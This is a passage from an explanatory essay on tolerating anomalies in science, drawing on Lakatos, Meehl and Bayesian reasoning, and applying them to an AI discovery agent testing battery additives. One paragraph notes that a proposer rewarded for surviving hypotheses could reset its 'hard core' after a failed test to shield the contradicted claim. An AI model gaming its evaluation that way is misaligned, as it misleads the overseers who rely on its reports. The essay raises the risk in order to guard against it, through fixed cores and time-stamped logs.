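| Result | Galle found Neptune | Nobody found Vulcan |
| Theoretical progress | Yes | Yes |
| Empirical progress | Yes | No |

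The proposals of Neptune and Vulcan had the same logic. Both kept the core, traced the anomaly to an auxiliary assumption, and specified where astronomers should look. In 1859, Vulcan even had an advantage, because Le Verrier had recently used the same method successfully to predict Neptune. The first proposal came to be seen as a triumph and the second as an ad hoc change only because astronomers found Neptune and never found Vulcan.

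The one-strike rule would have handled both cases badly. It would have rejected Newton's theory over Uranus shortly before the theory produced one of its greatest successes. Mercury's orbit did show that the theory is not exactly true, but the error was less than one-eightieth of a degree per century. Rejecting the theory over it would have left astronomers without a theory of gravitation for more than half a century.

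In November 1915, Albert Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity accounts for Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds without any new planet. His theory also reproduced the successes of Newton's and predicted how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight, which astronomers confirmed during an eclipse in 1919. It therefore met all three of Lakatos's conditions for falsifying Newton's theory. In Lakatos's words, Einstein's explanation turned "a dull anomaly into a brilliant 'refutation'". The measurements of Mercury had hardly changed, but astronomers now had a better theory to compare them with.

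A single failed change, such as the proposal of Vulcan, does not make a programme degenerate, because a programme needs only occasional successes. But Lakatos did not say how many failures in a row are too many, and Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, the standard can never show that a programme should be abandoned.

### Bohr's inconsistent atom

Lakatos's more extreme example is Bohr's theory of the atom, which contradicted well-established physics, whereas Newton's programme started from consistent laws. Ernest Rutherford had pictured the atom as electrons circling a nucleus. The accepted theory of electromagnetism implied that a circling electron should radiate away its energy and fall into the nucleus. In 1913, Bohr assumed that electrons in certain orbits do not radiate, and that an atom gives off light only when an electron jumps from one orbit to another.

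Bohr's theory gave the wavelengths of two known series of lines in the light from hydrogen and predicted other series, which experimenters found in 1914, 1922 and 1924. But it faced an anomaly from the start. The astronomer Edward Pickering had found a series of lines in the light of a star, and Alfred Fowler had produced the same series in a tube of hydrogen and helium. Both men attributed the lines to hydrogen, but according to Bohr's theory hydrogen could not produce them.

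Bohr replied that the lines came from helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons. He correctly predicted that they would also appear in a tube of helium and chlorine with no hydrogen.

Fowler then pointed out that the wavelengths differed slightly from Bohr's predictions. Bohr's model implied that a constant should be exactly 4 times as large for helium as for hydrogen, but the measured ratio was about 4.0016. Bohr answered that he had treated the nucleus as fixed, but the electron and the nucleus both move around their common centre of gravity. The correction replaces the electron's mass m with m/(1 + m/M), where M is the mass of the nucleus. It is slightly larger for hydrogen, because its nucleus is lighter, so the predicted ratio becomes 4.0016. Fowler accepted the result and joined Bohr's programme.

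Bohr dealt with each objection by changing an auxiliary assumption, and each change led to a precise prediction that could have failed. An agent that required its hypotheses to be consistent with established theory would have rejected the programme before these tests. Lakatos thought that scientists should set contradictions aside for a time but still treat them as problems to solve.

By the early 1920s, Bohr's programme was degenerating. For example, its formula for the light from two-atom molecules contained the term m², where m is a whole number. The formula did not match the measurements, so physicists replaced m² with m(m + 1). The new formula matched, but nothing in the theory explained why. Wave mechanics, which began with Louis de Broglie in 1924, soon overtook Bohr's programme. It also led to the discovery that electrons form diffraction patterns, as waves do.

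Wave mechanics later explained m(m + 1) too, so the ad hoc change had been correct. An ad hoc change does not yet count in the programme's favour, but it may still be true. An agent should therefore keep such changes in its log even if it gives them no credit.

These stories are weaker evidence for tolerance than they seem. Lakatos admitted that his account of Bohr was a simplified reconstruction, some of which readers should take with "tons of salt". He also chose programmes that had produced great successes, including his other main example, William Prout's hypothesis about atomic weights. The stories show that persistence sometimes succeeds, but to know how often, one would also have to count the programmes that scientists defended for decades without success.

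### Kuhn on anomalies

Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, had already argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists rarely abandon a theory because of anomalies. In his account, most research is *normal science*, done within a shared *paradigm*, a model achievement that shows a scientific community which problems to tackle and how. Scientists treat an anomaly as a puzzle, and if someone fails to solve it, colleagues tend to doubt that person's skill before they doubt the paradigm.

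Sometimes enough puzzles accumulate to cause a crisis, and the community may then switch to a new paradigm. Margaret Masterman, in another chapter of Lakatos and Musgrave's volume, lists some of Kuhn's signs of a crisis. The theory's complexity may grow faster than its accuracy, the trouble may spread, or outsiders with a new technique may easily solve the problem that caused the trouble.

Lakatos agreed with Kuhn that scientists tolerate anomalies, but disagreed about what should end that tolerance. He thought Kuhn had reduced scientific change to "mob psychology", because Kuhn treated a crisis as a loss of confidence, and a community can lose confidence for bad reasons. Kuhn rejected this reading in his reply. Lakatos wanted a standard that scientists could apply however confident their field was. He also wanted rival programmes to compete from early on, whereas Kuhn thought one paradigm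 usually dominates.

Kuhn's account is hard to turn directly into software because a discovery agent has no scientific community that could lose confidence. Masterman's first sign is the easiest to adapt. If a log shows that a programme has needed ten new assumptions in a year without its predictions becoming more accurate, a developer has reason to start work on a rival programme.

### Earning the right to a defence

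Lakatos judged a theory by how it developed after an anomaly, and the psychologist Paul Meehl also considered its earlier record. Meehl's *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990) argues that scientists should defend a theory against a failed test only if it has already made precise and unexpected predictions that succeeded or came close. He compared such a record to money in the bank. Any changes scientists make to defend the theory must leave its hard core intact, follow from that core, and lead to something new.

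Meehl held that a theory can be false in detail and still close to the truth. If a theory has repeatedly predicted something very unlikely, it probably contains some truth, because otherwise its success would be a "damn strange coincidence", a phrase he took from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. Such a theory is worth repairing. In a second paper from 1990, Meehl wrote that sometimes the evidence is such a mess that psychologists should give the theory up and work on something else. *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* presents this approach as combining Popper's falsificationism with Lakatos's idea of progress.

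The battery additive shows why precision matters. When the prediction was only that treated cells last longer, a useless additive had about a 6% chance of passing three tests. If the proposer instead predicts that treated cells will keep between 88% and 90% of their capacity after 500 cycles, and cells with a useless additive would land in that range only 5% of the time, then a useless additive is slightly less likely to pass one test of the precise prediction than three of the vague one.

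Meehl had noticed that many psychologists rely on vague predictions of this kind. In a passage Lakatos quotes, Meehl observed that better experiments make it harder for theories to pass tests in physics but easier in psychology. A physicist typically predicts a particular value, so more precise measurements are more likely to expose an error. A psychologist often predicts only that two groups will differ. Since most groups differ at least slightly, a large enough study will usually find a difference whether or not the theory is right.

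By Meehl's standard, astronomers were justified in defending Newton's theory when Mercury's orbit didn't fit it, because the theory had predicted the return of Halley's comet and the existence of Neptune, among much else. But Vulcan, the planet they proposed to explain the discrepancy, did not exist, so an excellent record justifies spending time on a defence but doesn't guarantee its success.

Lakatos and Meehl differ most over new theories. Lakatos wanted scientists to shelter a young programme "for a while from a powerful established rival", because its first successes may take years. Meehl's rule gives no such shelter to a theory without a track record. This difference matters a great deal for a discovery agent, since most of its hypotheses will be new. An agent that followed Meehl strictly would treat nearly all of them much as the one-strike rule does, while one that followed Lakatos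 would need some other way to limit how many young programmes it supports.

### A tolerant procedure for a discovery agent

A developer could turn Lakatos's ideas into a procedure like this:

1. Before testing begins, scientists record which claims belong to the hard core and how they plan to develop the rest.
2. If a test fails, the agent logs an anomaly and keeps working on the programme.
3. The proposer may change an auxiliary assumption, but must state a new prediction that follows from the change.
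4. The test designer tests that prediction. If it succeeds, the programme gets credit for it. If it fails, the log records an ad hoc change.
5. The agent also develops rival programmes, and moves its budget to one that explains the first programme's successes and makes further predictions that succeed.

The procedure protects less than it might seem to, because Lakatos's tolerance was for whole programmes, and "This additive makes cells last longer" is a single hypothesis. A battery programme might have as its hard core the claim that cells age mainly because the electrolyte reacts with an electrode, and that a thin film on the electrode can slow this down. Claims about particular additives would belong to the protective belt. An agent could treat those claims strictly, dropping an additive after a few bad results, and still keep the programme, just as Bohr replaced one model of the atom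 with the next.

Lakatos left the choice of the hard core to the scientists in the programme, and noted that the core usually emerges slowly, by trial and error. This is riskier when a proposer is rewarded when its hypotheses survive testing, because if it can choose the core after a failed test, it can protect whatever the test contradicted. Fixing the core in advance prevents this but sometimes protects the wrong claim. A sensible compromise would let the proposer suggest changes to the core and have scientists approve them before the next test.

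Lakatos also pointed out that the same theories and evidence can amount to progress in one order and degeneration in another. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, cells with the additive F062 failed quickly at a low dose but cycled stably at higher ones. If a proposer had responded to the low-dose failure by predicting success at higher doses, the later results would have counted as progress, but if it had mentioned the dose only after seeing all the results, it would merely have accommodated them. The agent's log therefore has to record when the proposer made each prediction.

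Even with an honest log, requiring a successful new prediction offers little protection if the predictions are easy. Suppose a useless additive fails, and the proposer tries one change after another, each with a new prediction that has a 40% chance of succeeding by luck. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6ᵏ after k independent attempts:

| Attempts | Each has a 40% chance of succeeding by luck | Each has a 5% chance |
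|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% |
| 3 | 78% | 14% |
| 5 | 92% | 23% |

If the predictions are easy, five attempts are enough to rescue almost any useless additive. Lakatos's rule therefore has to be combined with Meehl's requirement that predictions be risky, and the agent must count the failed attempts along with the successful one.

A related idea appears in *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that learn to predict how their environment behaves. The survey sorts these systems' abilities into three levels. At the lowest, an agent predicts one step ahead, and at the middle level it simulates many steps to compare plans. At the highest, called the Evolver, the agent revises its own model when predictions fail systematically and it cannot fix the problem by planning again with its current model. It must validate the revision before using it.

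Like Lakatos, Chu and colleagues expect an agent to try smaller repairs before changing its basic assumptions. But their agent revises its model when failures accumulate, whereas Lakatos would wait for a better theory. Their version is easier to automate because a program can count failures, but a developer still has to decide how many of them are systematic. The developer also has to make sure that validation uses new predictions. Otherwise, the agent could pass by fitting its model to the failures that prompted the revision, which Lakatos would call degeneration.

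Waiting for a better theory also causes trouble when none is available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether Lakatos wanted scientists to stay with a badly degenerating programme because it had no rival, and notes that he seemed willing to give up Marxism without a replacement. He also insisted that a degenerating programme can recover. A human scientist can continue such a programme as a side project, but an agent with a fixed number of experiments has to decide whether to use its next one on an old programme or a new one.

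## Sharing the blame for a failed test: Bayesian updating

An agent deciding whether to test an old hypothesis again or start testing a new one needs to know how much the results so far count against the old one. Bayesian updating gives each hypothesis a probability and changes it after each result, depending on how well the test separates true hypotheses from false ones. On this view, the one-strike rule and Lakatos's tolerance are both special cases. A failed test should rule out a hypothesis if a true one could never fail it, and should hardly matter if something else is much more likely to be at fault.

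### Bayes' rule in odds form

Let P(H) be the probability of a hypothesis H before a test, and P(H | E) its probability once the result E is in. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(E | H) is the probability of the result if H is true. The same formula holds for "not H". Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E) and leaves the odds form:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

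The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Odds of 3 to 1 in favour equal a probability of 75%.

In the battery example, a working additive fails a test 10% of the time and a useless one 60% of the time, so a failure divides the odds that the additive works by 6. A pass multiplies them by 90/40, or 2.25. Suppose a laboratory starts at even odds and records nine passes and one failure. The odds become 2.25⁹ / 6, or about 246 to 1 in favour. The one-strike rule would have discarded this additive, even though a working additive fails one test in ten on average. A useless additive averages four passes and six failures in ten tests, which gives odds of about 1,800 to 1 against.

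The starting odds matter too. If only one proposed additive in ten works, the laboratory should start at odds of 1 to 9, and the same ten results bring the odds to about 27 to 1, or 96%. Whether that is enough to stop testing depends on the laboratory's threshold.

We can multiply results together like this only if, once the hypothesis and the experiments are fixed, the outcome of one test gives no information about the outcome of another. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) states this assumption explicitly, but real laboratories often violate it.

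### When one failure is enough

The likelihood ratio of a failure is the false-refutation rate divided by the detection rate. If the detection rate stays at 60% and the false-refutation rate falls from 10% to 1%, a failure divides the odds by 60 instead of 6. At 0.1% it divides them by 600. If the false-refutation rate is exactly zero, a failure reduces the odds to zero, and no number of later passes can raise them. The one-strike rule is therefore Bayesian updating for tests that a true hypothesis never fails, such as checking whether a formula always gives primes. For other tests, the rule treats a small false-refutation rate as zero, which can be a serious mistake. Even at a rate of 0.1%, seven passes outweigh one failure.

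At the other extreme, if true and false hypotheses fail a test equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agent should ignore the result.

The formula also accounts for the value Lakatos and Meehl placed on risky predictions. If a working additive meets a precise prediction 90% of the time and a useless one meets it 5% of the time, a success multiplies the odds by 18, which outweighs an ordinary failure. A vague claim gains nothing, because almost any result is as probable if the claim is false as if it is true.

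Bayes' rule does not determine what to work on, though. *The Duhem Problem* (Critical Rationalism, 2018), a chapter of a philosophy thesis, cites the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who kept developing his theories despite knowing they had done badly in tests.

### Newton's theory and the speeding Moon

The battery calculation accounts for auxiliary assumptions, such as a working cycler, only through its error rates. To divide the blame for a failure, the agent has to give the auxiliary assumptions their own probability. The philosopher Jon Dorling did this in 1979 for a puzzle about the Moon, and simplified the argument in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982).

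Astronomers had found that the Moon was slowly speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained this, and scientists celebrated. Then John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected prediction no longer matched the observations. But the prediction also relied on an auxiliary assumption that the tides and similar influences hardly affect the Earth's rotation. If the Earth's rotation is slowing, the Moon will seem to speed up.

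Dorling estimated that a scientist of the time would have given Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption 0.6, and treated the two as independent. If both were true, the observed result could not occur. If the tides did matter, the result was unsurprising whether or not Newton was right. If Newton's theory was false and the tides did not matter, Dorling estimated that only 2% of rival theories, weighted by their probability, could explain the result.

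| Newton's theory | Auxiliary assumption | Probability before | Relative likelihood of the result | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.897 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0012 | 0.003 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.100 |

The last column shows each product divided by their total, 0.4012. The probability of Newton's theory falls only from 0.9 to 0.897, while that of the auxiliary assumption falls from 0.6 to 0.003. Blaming the auxiliary assumption was correct, since tidal friction does slow the Earth. Dorling also calculated the effect of the apparent success before Adams found the mistake. According to Critical Rationalism, that success would have raised the probability of Newton's theory to 0.996, so scientists had good reason to give it more weight than the failure.

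Dorling's 1982 paper shows that scientists' greater trust in the theory was only a small part of why it survived. If the theory starts with a probability of 0.6 and the auxiliary assumption with 0.9, they end at 0.56 and 0.07, so the auxiliary assumption still takes most of the blame. The decisive number is the 2%. Rival theories explained the Moon's motion no better than Newton's did, so the result gave scientists little reason to prefer them.

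A theory has no such protection when its rivals explain the result easily. Suppose a theory starts with a probability of 0.9 and its auxiliary assumption with 0.99. After the failed test, the theory's probability falls to 0.75 if only 2% of the rivals can explain the failure, and to 0.08 if all of them can. Dorling thought Marx was in the second position because he had predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism, while most rival theories led people to expect a rise.

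Dorling therefore defended tolerance only if the theory has a prior probability well above 0.5 and no plausible rival readily explains the anomaly. Lakatos also thought a theory was in danger only once a better one had appeared, but Dorling meant the 1979 paper as an attack on Lakatos's "cavalier attitude" to refutations. The philosopher Hartmann (2024), who favours Bayesian methods, doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed Lakatos.

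### Prout's hypothesis

Colin Howson and Peter Urbach applied the same method to chemistry in *Scientific Reasoning: The Bayesian Approach* (1989). In 1815, the English physician William Prout proposed that the atoms of heavier elements are made of hydrogen atoms. A carbon atom would be twelve hydrogen atoms crammed together, as Linda Hall Library's *William Prout* (2019) explains. Every atomic weight should then be a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's, but chemists measured chlorine at 35.83 instead of 36. Prout and the chemist Thomas Thomson blamed the measurements.

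Critical Rationalism reports that Howson and Urbach assigned starting probabilities of 0.9 to Prout's hypothesis and 0.6 to the auxiliary assumption that the measurements were accurate enough. After the chlorine result, the probability of the hypothesis fell to 0.878 and that of the auxiliary assumption fell to 0.073.

These figures follow if the result was twice as probable with Prout right and the measurements inaccurate as it was with Prout wrong. This is reasonable, because an inaccurate measurement of a true weight of 36 should still be near 36, whereas if Prout was wrong the weight could have been almost anything. As in the Moon example, the three remaining combinations start with probabilities of 0.36 (Prout right, measurements inaccurate), 0.06 (Prout wrong, measurements accurate) and 0.04 (Prout wrong, measurements inaccurate). Doubling the first gives 0.72 and a total of 0.82. The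 hypothesis is true only in the first combination, so its new probability is 0.72/0.82, or 0.878. The measurements are accurate only in the second, so the new probability that they are accurate is 0.06/0.82, or 0.073.

Here the blame depends mainly on the starting probabilities. If we swap them, so that the hypothesis starts at 0.6 and the measurements at 0.9, the hypothesis falls to 0.23 and the measurements only to 0.69. Howson and Urbach considered their result robust, because a hypothesis that starts at 0.7 still ends at 0.65, with the measurements at 0.21. But many chemists outside Britain doubted Prout from the beginning, and the Belgian chemist Jean Stas came to believe the hypothesis was an illusion. A sceptic who started at 0.3 would have ended at 0.26, with the measurements at 0.45, and would have had no reason to defend Prout.

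The sceptics were closer to the truth. The modern figure for chlorine is 35.45, which is no nearer to a whole number. Natural chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights, which nineteenth-century chemists could not separate. Howson and Urbach's calculation can therefore show that Prout's defenders were reasonable given what they believed, even though the belief was wrong. The defence was still useful to chemistry, since Prout's ideas inspired ever more accurate measurements of atomic weights, according to Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*.

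### Choosing probabilities to excuse a theory

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks calculations like these do not solve Duhem's problem. In *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (1996), she compares them to a homework assignment in which the student is given the verdict and has to find probabilities that produce it. If the theory and the auxiliary assumption swap roles throughout Dorling's example, the blame falls on Newton's theory instead. Duhem's problem then becomes how to justify the probabilities.

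Howson and Urbach reply that deductive logic does not supply its own premises either, and nobody calls it subjective for that reason. Bayesians also argue that evidence soon outweighs the starting probabilities. In the battery example, after nine passes and one failure, a laboratory that starts at 90% will be at 99.95%, and one that starts at 10% will be at 96%.

This second reply works for the additive, but not for Duhem's problem in general. If every test relies on the same theory and the same auxiliary assumption, repeating the test does little to show which is false, and two scientists who disagree about that can go on disagreeing. They need to test the auxiliary assumption on its own, which is central to Mayo's alternative. She argues that scientists should not blame the theory until the auxiliary assumption has passed a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were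 false. Nor should they blame the auxiliary assumption without positive evidence against it. In the Moon example, Mayo would have said only that the blame was still undecided, whereas Dorling, with his figure of 0.003, in effect assigned it.

A discovery agent can use ideas from both sides. It can record its probabilities before the test and base them on data, such as how often the cycler has failed its calibration checks. If the blame then depends heavily on a probability the agent has no data for, the agent should log the cause as undecided and run a check. The philosopher John Earman, whom Mayo quotes, agrees that the Bayesian calculation does not solve Duhem's problem but finds it an illuminating way to represent the problem. That representation is useful to an agent because it shows which assumption to check next.

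### Explanations nobody has listed

Bayes' rule also needs the probability of the result if the hypothesis is false. The laboratory can estimate this for the additive, because "false" means that the additive does nothing, and it can run the same test on additives it knows to be useless. For Newton's theory, "false" covers every other possible theory, including those nobody has thought of. In Le Verrier's time, for example, no astronomer could have calculated how probable Mercury's orbit was under general relativity. Dorling meant his 2% to allow for unknown rivals, but it could only be a guess. Mayo also objects that Dorling left a probability of just 0.1 for all the alternatives, and mentions the philosopher Abner Shimony's advice to reserve much more for ideas still to come.

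The probability of a test result under an unlisted cause can determine whether the result raises or lowers confidence in the leading explanation. Suppose an agent assigns 80% probability to its leading explanation of why a manufacturer's battery cells swell, and 20% to "something not on the list". A test then produces a result that had a 5% chance if the leading explanation is right. The leading explanation rises to 95% if an unlisted cause had a 1% chance of producing that result, but falls to 29% if it had a 50% chance. The agent cannot measure this chance because it does not know what the unlisted cause is.

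One way around the difficulty is to compare only stated hypotheses, because the odds between two of them do not depend on the unstated ones. But an agent that relies on such comparisons alone may become very confident in the best of several wrong hypotheses. When a result is improbable under every stated hypothesis, the agent should ask the proposer for new ones before it updates further.

### Strevens, Fitelson and Waterman

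Michael Strevens, in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), made a different complaint about Dorling's method. To use it, a scientist must say how probable the result is in each remaining case, and those numbers largely settle who gets the blame. Strevens argued that this begs the question against anyone who thinks Duhem's problem has no solution. The proposed replacement uses a single fact about the result, which is that it rules out the hypothesis H and the auxiliary assumption A both being true:

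New P(H) = P(H) × [1 − P(A | H)] / [1 − P(H and A)]

The formula always lowers the probability of the hypothesis, unless the agent was already certain of it or certain that the auxiliary assumption was false. It lowers it more if scientists trust the auxiliary assumption, and less if they trust the hypothesis. With starting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the three approaches give different answers:

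| | Theory after the failure | Auxiliary assumption after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Dorling (Moon) | 0.897 | 0.003 |
| Howson and Urbach (chlorine) | 0.878 | 0.073 |
| Strevens's formula | 0.783 | 0.130 |

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that Strevens's simplification is a much stronger assumption than it looks. The formula gives the full effect of a result on the hypothesis only if the result is exactly as probable when the hypothesis is true and the auxiliary assumption false as when the hypothesis is false. In the Moon example, these probabilities are far apart. Strevens answered that Fitelson and Waterman had misread his strategy, which was to isolate the part of the effect that comes from ruling out the combination of the hypothesis and the auxiliary assumption. A scientist can account for the rest separately.

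For a discovery agent, the dispute is about how much of a result to use. Strevens's formula is a sensible default when the log records only that a prediction failed, but if the log also contains the readings, relying on the formula would discard evidence. A voltage far above a cell's operating limit, like the one Pang and colleagues found, is evidence of a fault in the equipment or the cell, however much the laboratory trusted its cycler beforehand.

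### Ten failures on one broken cycler

Suppose the battery additive fails ten tests in a row. If the agent starts at even odds and divides them by 6 after each failure, it ends at about 60 million to 1 against. But if all ten tests ran on the same cycler, one fault could have caused every failure.

To allow for this, let the cycler have a 5% chance of a lasting fault that makes every additive fail. When the cycler is sound, let working additives fail 5.3% of the time and useless ones 57.9%. A single test then has the same overall error rates as before, 10% and 60%, so the two calculations agree after one failure. After that they separate quickly:

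| Failures in a row | Probability that the additive works, if errors are independent | The same probability, if the cycler may be broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 3% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.000002% | 48% |

From the third failure on, each one makes it more likely that the additive works. Even a useless additive should pass about four tests in ten on a working cycler, so ten straight failures are hard to explain unless the cycler is faulty. By then the probability that the cycler is broken has risen from 5% to 96%. Results from a broken cycler are no evidence about the additive, so the probability that the additive works returns almost to 50%.

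Better detection would help, but failures on this cycler alone can never divide the odds that the additive works by more than 20. A working additive has at least a 5% chance of failing every test, because the cycler may be broken, and a useless one has at most a 100% chance. The same kind of limit applied to OPERA's neutrino timings, which all depended on one loose fibre.

This problem affects a mixed record much less, because a single pass shows that the cycler does not have the fault. Nine passes and one failure still give odds of about 134 to 1 in favour, compared with 246 to 1 under independence.

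After ten failures, the most useful next step is to run an additive that is already known to work on the same cycler. If it fails too, the cycler is almost certainly broken, and the agent should disregard all ten results. If it passes, the cycler works, and each of the ten failures divides the odds in favor of the original additive by 11. The odds against that additive are then about 26 billion to 1, provided the tests share no other fault, such as an error in the analysis code.

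## Running totals and stopping thresholds

Bayes' rule gives a laboratory new odds after every result, but it does not determine when to stop testing. A discovery agent also needs a stopping rule, because each extra test of one additive uses cells and cycler time that could go to another. One solution is to keep a running total of the evidence and act when it crosses a threshold fixed beforehand.

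### Wald's sequential test

The best-known rule of this kind, the *sequential probability ratio test*, came out of weapons testing. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts how the US Navy compared two projectile designs during the Second World War by firing them in pairs. The standard method fixed the number of firings in advance, for example at 1,000. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that an experienced officer could often see the answer after a few hundred. The economists Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis worked on the problem without fully solving it, then took it to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published a solution in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

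The test compares two hypotheses, such as "the additive works" and "the additive does nothing". After each result, the laboratory multiplies together all the likelihood ratios so far. Let α be the acceptable probability of accepting a useless additive, and β the acceptable probability of dropping a working one. Wald's recommended thresholds are:

- Accept the additive if the product is at least (1 − β)/α.
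- Drop it if the product is at most β/(1 − α).
- Otherwise, run another test.

If α and β are both 5%, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19. For a laboratory that starts at even odds, the product equals the odds that the additive works. Each pass multiplies them by 2.25 and each failure divides them by 6:

| Results so far | Odds that the additive works | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| One failure | 1 to 6 | Continue |
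| Two failures | 1 to 36 | Drop |
| Three passes | 11 to 1 | Continue |
| Four passes | 26 to 1 | Accept |
| One failure, then six passes | 22 to 1 | Accept |

If the laboratory follows this rule, it will drop about 2.2% of working additives and accept about 3.8% of useless ones. Both figures are below 5% because the odds usually jump past a threshold instead of landing exactly on it. The laboratory will run an average of 5.6 tests on a working additive and 4.8 on a useless one. A plan with a fixed number of tests would need eight per additive to keep both error rates within 5%. According to the University of St Andrews, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz showed in 1948 that the sequential test has optimal properties. Among tests with error rates at least as low, none needs fewer observations on average.

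The rule can be compared with one-strike refutation on the earlier list of 1,000 additives, of which 100 work:

| Rule | Working additives kept | Useless additives kept | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strike, up to three tests each | 73 | 58 | 1,675 |
| One strike, up to ten tests each | 35 | 0 | 2,150 |
| Wald's test | 98 | 35 | 4,900 |

Wald's test keeps nearly all the working additives but uses about 50 tests for each one, compared with 23 under the three-test version of the one-strike rule. The extra tests are easiest to justify when only one hypothesis is right, because the chance of discarding it falls from 27% to about 2%.

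About a quarter of the additives that Wald's test accepts are useless, even though α is 5%. The threshold limits the share of useless additives that get through, but here useless additives outnumber working ones by nine to one. The laboratory can allow for this by starting at odds of 1 to 9 that an additive works. A failure on the first test then lowers the odds to 1 to 54, and the laboratory drops the additive, as the one-strike rule would. It also drops an additive that fails after one pass, but a failure after two passes only lowers the odds to about 1 to 11, so testing continues. A hypothesis from an unreliable proposer can therefore survive a failure only after passing enough tests, much as Meehl recommended for theories.

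All these figures assume that errors are independent. If the cycler has a 5% chance of being broken, as in the earlier example, the simple rule will drop at least 5% of working additives, however good the other tests are. A laboratory can avoid this by including the possible fault in its likelihoods. Even an unbroken run of failures then never lowers the probability that the additive works below about 13%, which is well above the 5% threshold for dropping it. The laboratory would have to check the cycler or use another one before dropping the additive.

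### Stopping a clinical trial for futility

Medical researchers also stop some experiments early. In many clinical trials, an independent committee reviews the results at planned points and can recommend stopping for *futility*, meaning the trial is unlikely to show a benefit even if it runs to the end. A common measure is conditional power, the probability that the finished trial will succeed, given the data so far and an assumed effect size.

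Suppose the battery laboratory plans eight tests and will accept an additive that fails no more than two. If the first two tests fail, the other six must all pass, because a third failure would rule out acceptance. A working additive would pass all six 53% of the time, so a futility rule based on the assumption that the additive works would probably let the tests continue. Under Wald's test, the laboratory would already have dropped the additive.

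The rules differ because conditional power measures the planned trial's chance of success, while Wald's odds measure the evidence about the hypothesis. A trial can also become futile because too few patients enrol, which is not evidence against the drug. A discovery agent should therefore log "stopped for futility" separately from "refuted", so that it can return to the hypothesis if a larger experiment becomes possible.

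Trials usually demand stronger evidence to stop early for benefit than for futility, because a false claim of benefit could put an ineffective treatment into use. An agent can make a similar choice with Wald's thresholds. If wrongly dropping a working additive would be an especially serious mistake, the laboratory can lower β to 1% and leave α at 5%. The lower threshold becomes 1 to 95, so dropping an additive takes three straight failures instead of two, while four straight passes are still enough to accept one.

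### Advisers that make mistakes

Wald's test requires the laboratory to know how often true and false hypotheses fail tests. Learning theorists have found rules that work without these rates. In their setup, an agent makes a series of yes-or-no predictions with the help of N advisers and learns the right answer after each one. An adviser could be a hypothesis about which kinds of additive work, used to predict whether the next additive will pass its test.

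*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) compares two ways of treating an adviser that errs. The *halving algorithm* drops an adviser at its first error and follows the majority of those that remain. Whenever the majority is wrong, it drops at least half of the remaining advisers. If one of N advisers is perfect, the algorithm therefore makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or no more than 9 for 1,000 advisers. But if every adviser errs at some point, the algorithm eventually drops them all and has nothing left to base predictions on.

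The *weighted majority algorithm* keeps every adviser and lowers the weight of those that err. In the simple version that Blum, in *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning* (1998), presents, each adviser starts with a weight of 1 and loses half of its current weight at each error. The agent makes whichever prediction has more total weight behind it. If the best adviser errs m times, the agent's number of mistakes M satisfies:

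M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ N)

The proof is short:

1. The total weight starts at N.
2. When the agent is wrong, at least half the weight was behind the wrong prediction. Halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total, so after M mistakes the total is at most N × (3/4)ᴹ.
3. The best adviser still has a weight of (1/2)ᵐ, and the total cannot be smaller than this.
4. Therefore (1/2)ᵐ ≤ N × (3/4)ᴹ. Solving for M gives M ≤ (m + log₂ N) / log₂(4/3), and 1/log₂(4/3) is about 2.41.

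With 1,000 advisers, an agent using weighted majority makes at most 48 mistakes if the best adviser makes ten. The halving algorithm has no mistake bound in this case. If one adviser is perfect, the bound is 24 for weighted majority and 9 for halving, so tolerating errors raises the bound by 15.

The two algorithms differ only in the size of the penalty. Littlestone and Warmuth's algorithm multiplies an adviser's weight by a fixed number after each mistake, and setting that number to zero produces the halving algorithm. Halving the weight matches Bayes' rule if each result has a one-in-three chance of being misleading. Reducing it to zero, as the one-strike rule does, is right only if results are never misleading.

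A smaller penalty and some randomness improve the guarantee when even the best adviser makes many mistakes. Blum describes a version in which the agent follows an adviser picked at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If each error multiplies an adviser's weight by 3/4, the agent's expected number of mistakes is less than 1.15m + 4 ln N, where m is the number of mistakes the best adviser makes and N is the number of advisers. With 1,000 advisers and a best adviser that errs 100 times, this bound is about 143, compared with about 265 for the simple version.

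Another variant suits Lakatos's view that a degenerating programme can recover. Littlestone and Warmuth never let an adviser's weight fall below a minimum, so an adviser that has long predicted badly can regain influence quickly once it starts predicting well. Each time a different adviser becomes the best, the bound rises by an amount proportional to log N.

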